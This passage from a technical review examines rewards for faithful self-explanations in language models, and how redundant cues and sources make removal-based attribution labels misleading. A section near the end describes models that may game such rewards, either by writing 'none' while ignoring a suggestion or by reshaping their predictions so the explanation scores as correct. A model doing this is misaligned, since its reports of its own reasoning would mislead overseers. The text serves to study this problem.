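$$g(x_o, r_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c$$

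where g is the simulator's prediction. The simulator reads the original question x_o, the model's reasoning r_o and its answer y_o, and predicts its answer y_c to the altered question x_c.

In the first version, the original question contains a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and the altered question omits it. To predict the change, the simulator needs to know whether the cue determined the answer, so this test rewards much the same information as the removal labels above. In the second version, a language model writes a related question, such as one asking about the least of something instead of the most. The reasoning then has to reveal something more general about how the model answers.

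If the simulator fails, the model being trained makes up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that it passes. Training then makes the reasoning that passed more likely and the reasoning that failed less likely. For the related questions, where rewriting succeeds less often, Hase and Potts also sample 16 responses to each question and use any that pass.

They scored the cue version by G-mean, the geometric mean of how often the simulator detects a cue that changed the answer and how often it recognizes a cue that had no effect. Training raised G-mean by 31 to 48 percentage points on four datasets for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. On sentence pairs from SNLI, the simulator detected 12% of influential cues before training and 87% after, with a false-alarm rate below 3%.

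The gains on related questions were much smaller, about two percentage points of simulator accuracy. To find out where they came from, Hase and Potts ran a second simulator that saw the original answer but not the reasoning. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from more informative reasoning.

Rewriting was also faster than reinforcement learning alone. It reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. On new kinds of cue, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning levelled off at about 67%.

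The method worked poorly for cues against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one.

### Rewards from other kinds of attribution

All the labels described so far come from changing the input or the model's internal activations and observing the output. None of these methods uses Shapley values or gradients as the correct explanation. A closely related design in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gets its signal from an interpretability method instead. Its reward for a response y is

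$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{base}}(y) + \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}\{B_{\mathrm{CoT}}(y) = B_{\mathrm{INT}}(y)\}$$

Each response's score is the sum of two terms. The first rewards a correct answer. The second adds a bonus of λ when what the written reasoning indicates about the model, B_CoT, matches what the interpretability method finds, B_INT. If λ is large, a wrong answer with matching reasoning can score higher than a correct answer whose reasoning doesn't match. One version of the training pairs the three highest-scoring responses in each group with the three lowest and trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair.

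*Truthful or Fabricated?*, a 2025 paper, gives information from an altered prompt to the reward model that scores responses, instead of using that information as a label. The researchers sample the model's response to a counterfactual version of each prompt and use it to decide when to add information to the reward model's input. This lets the reward model take account of how the model behaved on the altered prompt, which the original response alone doesn't show. The researchers then train the model to prefer the highest-scoring of ten responses to the lowest-scoring one.

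Language-model training also uses Shapley values for a different purpose. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes a method that uses them to divide the reward for a whole response among its parts, so that training can reinforce the parts that contributed most to it. The model does not learn to report these scores as reasons for its answer.

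## What redundancy does to attribution targets

Removing one feature at a time can leave a prediction unchanged even when the features together determine it. Researchers who use this method to make training labels may teach a model to give an arbitrary reason for a prediction, or to report that there was none.

### Labels when either of two words is enough

Suppose a classifier labels a text negative if it contains "hate" OR "awful", and positive otherwise. It labels "I hate this awful Monday" negative. As with the two credit flags under OR, removing any single word doesn't change the label, so all five removal effects are zero.

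Doi and colleagues label each text with the word that has the largest removal effect. Here five words would tie under their rule, and a program that takes the first of them would choose "I". Language models output probabilities, so exact ties are rare, but tiny differences can determine the label. If removing "hate" lowers the probability of "negative" from 99.0% to 98.6% and removing "awful" lowers it to 98.5%, the label is "awful".

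A classifier that needs both "hate" AND "awful" would also get a one-word label, so a model can't learn from these labels to distinguish an essential word from one that had a substitute. If the choice between substitutes follows no pattern, the model can't learn to predict it either. At best, it can give each word a probability of 1/2, and its answer will still name only one.

If a word counts as influential only when removing it alone changes the answer, redundant words would all be labelled as having no influence. Cheah and colleagues' reward has a similar problem. They insert a phrase and reward the model for mentioning it only if the answer changes. Suppose the question already contains one opinion in favour of C, and that is enough to make the model answer C. Inserting a second such opinion changes nothing, so the model earns the reward by not mentioning it, even though the same opinion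 would have counted as influential if it had been added first.

Hase and Potts reward reasoning that lets a second model predict the answer to an altered question. If the prompt contained two cues that were each sufficient for the answer, and the altered version omitted only one, the answer would stay the same. Reasoning that mentioned neither cue could then still earn the reward.

These cases follow from the published rules, but none of the three groups tested them. Cheah and colleagues inserted one phrase per prompt, and Hase and Potts used one cue. Some of the tweets Doi and colleagues used must contain redundant words, but the group did not identify which ones.

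### The ceiling on one-word explanations

The tweet task has only two classes, so if removing any single word changes the prediction, removing Doi and colleagues' label word does too. No one-word explanation can therefore score higher than their labels, which scored 34.2% for the 7B model and 30.4% for the 13B model. In about two thirds of cases, removing the label word left the prediction unchanged.

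Doi and colleagues do not mention this ceiling, but it makes their results look better. After training, the 7B model's explanations reached 88% of its ceiling, up from 35%, and the 13B model's reached 84%, up from 46%. These percentages are approximate because the scores and ceilings come from different tweets, and because training may have changed the ceilings.

The argument fails with three or more classes. Suppose a model gives classes A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Removing one word changes these to 40%, 30% and 30%, and removing a second word instead changes them to 42%, 45% and 13%. The first word has the larger effect on A and becomes the label, but only removing the second changes the prediction, from A to B. The label scores for Doi and colleagues' sentence pairs and headlines would therefore not be upper limits.

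Redundancy is only one possible reason why redacting a single word rarely changes a prediction. The evidence may be spread over many words, as when a model needs any two of three negative words, so that no single word is necessary or sufficient. Doi and colleagues also replace the missing word with a visible redaction mark, so the model may guess the word from its context.

The score could also be low because the model has a default answer. It must output "positive" or "negative" even when every word is blanked out. If that output is "negative", blanking out a whole tweet that the model already classifies as negative doesn't change the output, even if the tweet has no redundant words.

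When the trained models could name any number of words, they scored well above these ceilings (0.451 for the 7B model and 0.435 for the 13B model). This suggests that some predictions change only when several words are removed together, but it doesn't show whether those words were redundant or had effects that merely added up. Keeping one of the words and removing the others would help to distinguish these cases, because if the words are redundant, any one of them should be enough to preserve the prediction.

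### Two sources that support the same answer

The same problem can arise with whole sources instead of words. Suppose a user suggests the answer X and a search tool also returns X. The model answers X if it has either source, but not if it has neither.

CREDIT, the method of Zhou and colleagues, removes one source at a time and samples four new answers. If it removes either the suggestion or the tool output, the other is still there and all four answers are X, so neither source counts as influential. The training target is then "none". Zhou and colleagues instruct the model to write "none" if it answered from its own knowledge alone, which it did not do here.

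The table compares this case with four others. In every row, the model answers X when it has both sources.

| With neither source | With the suggestion only | With the tool output only | What the answer needed | CREDIT's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not X | X | X | at least one source | none |
| not X | X | not X | the suggestion | the suggestion |
| not X | not X | X | the tool output | the tool output |
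| not X | not X | not X | both sources | both |
| X | X | X | neither source | none |

The top and bottom rows have the same target, although the supplied information determined the answer in the top row and made no difference in the bottom row. Adding a source can also remove the credit another source would have received. If the user's suggestion had been the only source in the top row, CREDIT would have labelled it influential.

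This applies Zhou and colleagues' definition to a case they did not test. They gave the model either a single source or two or three sources with conflicting answers. They also state that their label measures dependence, not internal reliance. In that sense both zeros are correct, because removing either source alone would not change the answer. But it is a mistake to combine them into "none". "No single source was necessary" would be true, but it would also be true in the bottom row.

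The labels become partly random if one source is only sometimes enough for the model to answer X. If the model answers X 90% of the time with one source, CREDIT labels the other non-influential about 95% of the time. If it answers X half the time, CREDIT labels the other source influential in 31% of cases and non-influential in 31%, and discards the remaining 38%.

Conflicting sources can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a model answers X with no sources, Y when a search tool returns Y, and X when the user also suggests X. Removing the suggestion changes the answer from X to Y, so the suggestion counts as the cause under this target, even though the model would have answered X with neither source. The claim that the model would not have answered X without the suggestion is true only when the tool output is present.

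### When the model already knows the answer

The most common redundancy in Zhou and colleagues' data is between a suggestion and the model's own knowledge. In one set of questions, untrained Qwen3-8B answered 341 correctly without help. When a user suggested the correct answer, it got 334 of these right, and CREDIT's rule labels the suggestion non-influential in all 334. The label correctly indicates that the model would have given the same answer without the suggestion, but it doesn't show whether the model recalled the answer or copied it.

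Sometimes the written reasoning suggests that the model copied the supplied answer. In one case, the model did not recognise the phrase "Quality Vandal" and went with the search result, although it had given the same answer in three of four attempts without the result. The trained model credited the search result, and Zhou and colleagues counted this as an error. Such errors were more common when three of the four answers matched the supplied one (40% of cases) than when all four did (16%). Some of the attributions counted as errors may accurately describe how the model produced that particular response.

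*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) studies the same ambiguity in methods that score passages supplied with a question. A passage can get a score near zero because it is irrelevant or because the model already learned the same facts.

Trinh and colleagues measured how much accuracy the highest-scoring passages provided alone, and how much was lost without them. In one test with a Llama 3 model, the top two passages gave 59% of the accuracy gain from the full set, but removing them lost only 19% of it. They interpret this to mean that the remaining passages contain the same information. A label based only on removal would understate how useful the top two were.

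### Tests with repeated evidence

None of the studies that train self-explanations put two agreeing cues in one prompt on purpose. The closest experiment tests how models answer questions about documents that state a fact more than once. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a sample of 154 questions about long documents, 19.5% had a copy of a required fact outside the location marked as the correct evidence.

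They then gave four models six-page extracts, some of which contained the fact at least twice. They covered either the marked location alone or every location they had found, and checked which correct answers stayed correct.

| Model | Correct answers tested | Survived covering the marked location | Survived covering every location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
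| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

For 41% to 56% of the answers, depending on the model, covering one location made no difference but covering all the locations made the answer wrong. A rule that removes one piece at a time would label the marked location as having no influence in these cases. Covering random lines of the same total area changed far fewer answers (4% to 10%), so the loss of text alone does not explain the result.

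The samples are small, and the researchers chose extracts that contained copies. They may also have underestimated the effect, because some facts remained visible in a figure or logo after they had covered every location they knew of.

Yuan and colleagues also tested ContextCite, which removes random parts of the input and fits a linear model to the changes in output. On average, the passage with the marked evidence ranked 13th when the fact had copies and about third when it did not. Its score was about a third as high with copies, but the scores of all the copies added up to about the same total. ContextCite therefore divided the credit among the copies, as Shapley values do for the OR model. A training label that kept only the top-scoring passage would lose this information.

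Filtering out ambiguous cases doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves few examples of redundancy. Yuan and colleagues examined DocAttriBench, a benchmark that identifies the correct evidence by masking parts of a page and drops unclear cases. The benchmark kept 68% of the questions without copies but only 37% of those with copies. The researchers didn't have its filtering records, so they can't be sure the filter caused the gap. A model trained on labels selected this way would see few redundant cases and might do badly on them without this showing in its test scores.

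Basu and Chakraborty varied how many cues a task contained and whether the cues conflicted. They deleted sentences from the model's reasoning but left the cues in place. For three of their four models, deletions changed the answer most often or second most often when the cues conflicted, as in a review that praises the story and criticises the acting. This fits the idea that individual reasoning steps matter more when cues conflict, but it doesn't show how a model would explain an answer that two cues support.

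### When the Rashomon effect matters

A label can be correct even if other models are equally accurate. If a bank uses the credit model "x1", the correct label for a borrower with both flags set is x1, even though the model "x2" would give the same answer. Redundancy inside a single model, as in "x1 OR x2", is a separate problem. The Rashomon effect matters when the labels describe a different model from the one that gives the explanation.

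This happens most directly when researchers reuse labels. If the bank used labels from the model "x1" to train explanations for the model "x2", the labels would be wrong for every borrower with both flags set. Cheah and colleagues avoid this by making separate labels for each model. In Zhou and colleagues' validation set, the labels differed between the models they compared on 28 of 164 items (17%). The models also differed in accuracy, so the Rashomon effect is not the only possible cause.

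Labels from an earlier version of the same model can also become wrong. Before CREDIT training, wrong suggestions overturned 51% of the answers that one of Zhou and colleagues' models, a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1, got right without help. After training, they overturned 40%. The model's accuracy on a separate test set stayed the same, so accuracy alone would not have shown that its reliance on suggestions had changed. For the two Qwen models, the share of overturned answers changed by at most one percentage point.

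Trinh and colleagues compared attribution methods' rankings of passages before and after fine-tuning a model on some of the information in those passages. For Llama 3, the two rankings scored only 0.36 to 0.43 for agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top places. Two random rankings of six passages, the number in the dataset they built, would score about 0.33 on average.

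They treat this disagreement as a fault, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned its contents. But if the label is meant to show what the model depends on, it should change when the model no longer needs the passage. The rankings may also have changed for other reasons, such as instability in the attribution methods.

Conditional value functions raise the same problem without a second model, because labels based on them would be the same for all four credit models. None of the training methods discussed here uses conditional value functions, but a removal test could have a similar problem if researchers filled each gap with a likely word instead of a redaction mark. If the new word meant the same as the old one, the removal effect would be close to zero even if the model relied on the old word.

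### Changing the model to fit the explanation

If the reward depends on a model's current behaviour, training may change that behaviour instead of the explanation. Zhou and colleagues observed a possible case in their reinforcement-learning variant, which rewarded the model when its final line matched the suggestion's influence. The average accuracy of the training responses rose from 0.63 to 0.79, even though the reward did not depend on whether the answer was right. They point out that a model can earn this reward by ignoring the suggestion and writing "none". Ignoring the suggestion probably improves the answers, but it doesn't make the model better at reporting influence.

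Redundant features allow such changes with little or no loss of accuracy. Suppose a model is rewarded for naming a feature whose removal changes the answer. The model "x1 OR x2" can never receive this reward when both flags are set, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. If it became "x1" or "x1 AND x2", it could receive the reward and would be just as accurate as long as the flags always match. Either change would make the explanation correct by making the prediction easier to overturn. This is a prediction based on the form of the reward, and nobody has tested it.

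Several designs limit the risk. Li and colleagues keep the model they are explaining fixed and train a copy. Cheah and colleagues apply the reward only to the explanation, though the answer comes from the same weights and may still change. When Hase and Potts train on cues, they add 80% of the altered questions, with the model's own answers, to the training data. Adding the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the credit data would have the same effect, because a model could no longer switch from "x1" to "x2" without making errors. This method protects only the kinds of altered input that researchers include.

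### Better targets and what they cost

The tweets in Doi and colleagues' training data average about 13 words. A 13-word text has 13 single words to remove, 78 pairs, and 8,191 non-empty subsets. The table assumes a text of this length for the "hate" and "awful" example. It shows the results for different targets and how many altered texts the model would have to process.

| Target | Either word is enough (OR) | Both words are needed (AND) | Altered texts |
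|---|---|---|---|
| Word with the largest removal effect | one word | one word | 13 |
| Every word whose removal changes the answer | none | both words | 13 |
| Words that tie for the largest removal effect | all 13 words | both words | 13 |
| Effect of removing a chosen group | the pair matters | the pair matters | 1 per group |
| Effects of removing each word and keeping each word alone | each is sufficient, neither is necessary | each is necessary, neither is sufficient | 26 |
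| Effects of removing single words and pairs | only removing the pair matters | removing either word matters | 91 |
| Every minimal sufficient set | {hate} and {awful} | {hate, awful} | up to 8,191 |

Allowing ties doesn't help with removal effects, because redundant words tie with irrelevant ones at zero. With Shapley values, "hate" and "awful" would tie with each other but not with the irrelevant words. However, their values would be the same whether the prediction needs only one of the two words (OR) or both (AND).

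Scoring a group takes little compute if researchers know which features belong together. They know this in Zhou and colleagues' data, because each source supports a known answer. They could remove the sources that support X both one at a time and all together. With two sources, this would require 12 new answers instead of eight. The extra compute would be smaller still during training, because CREDIT already samples four answers to each question without any sources. The label could then record that either source would have been enough.

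In ordinary documents, someone has to find the copies of a fact before covering them. Yuan and colleagues used a model to search for passages that state the same fact, then covered them all. With three models, this closed 78% of the gap between covering the marked location and covering every known copy, though the search still missed many copies. Covering every passage that contained a key phrase or number changed at least as many answers, but it covered three times the area, including much unrelated text. Neither method can show which copy the model used, because when two passages state the same fact, the answer may stay the same after either one is removed.

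Removing words in pairs detects redundancy between two words but misses it among three, because removing any two leaves the third. Listing every minimal sufficient set would detect redundancy among any number of words, but it takes far more computation. Doi and colleagues needed about 21 hours of GPU time to build their datasets with the 7B model. If removing words took up most of that time, testing pairs as well would take about 150 hours, and testing every subset about 13,000. Longer texts would increase these times, and some predictions have too many minimal sufficient sets for anyone to read.

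Another option is to train the model to predict what would happen if a given part of the input were missing, instead of asking it for "the reason". Li and colleagues define this question for any subset of the input, but in their experiment they removed only one hint at a time. The question has a definite answer even when reasons are redundant. For the model with two agreeing sources, the correct prediction is that removing either the suggestion or the tool output alone changes nothing, but removing both changes the answer.

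Each training example needs only one altered input, so researchers could sample a few questions about each of many texts instead of testing all 8,191 subsets of one text. The sample would have to include questions about groups of sources, and nobody has tested whether a model trained this way would answer them correctly when its sources agree. Users would also need to ask about groups, because someone who asked about the suggestion and the tool output separately would get two correct answers and might still wrongly conclude that neither source mattered.
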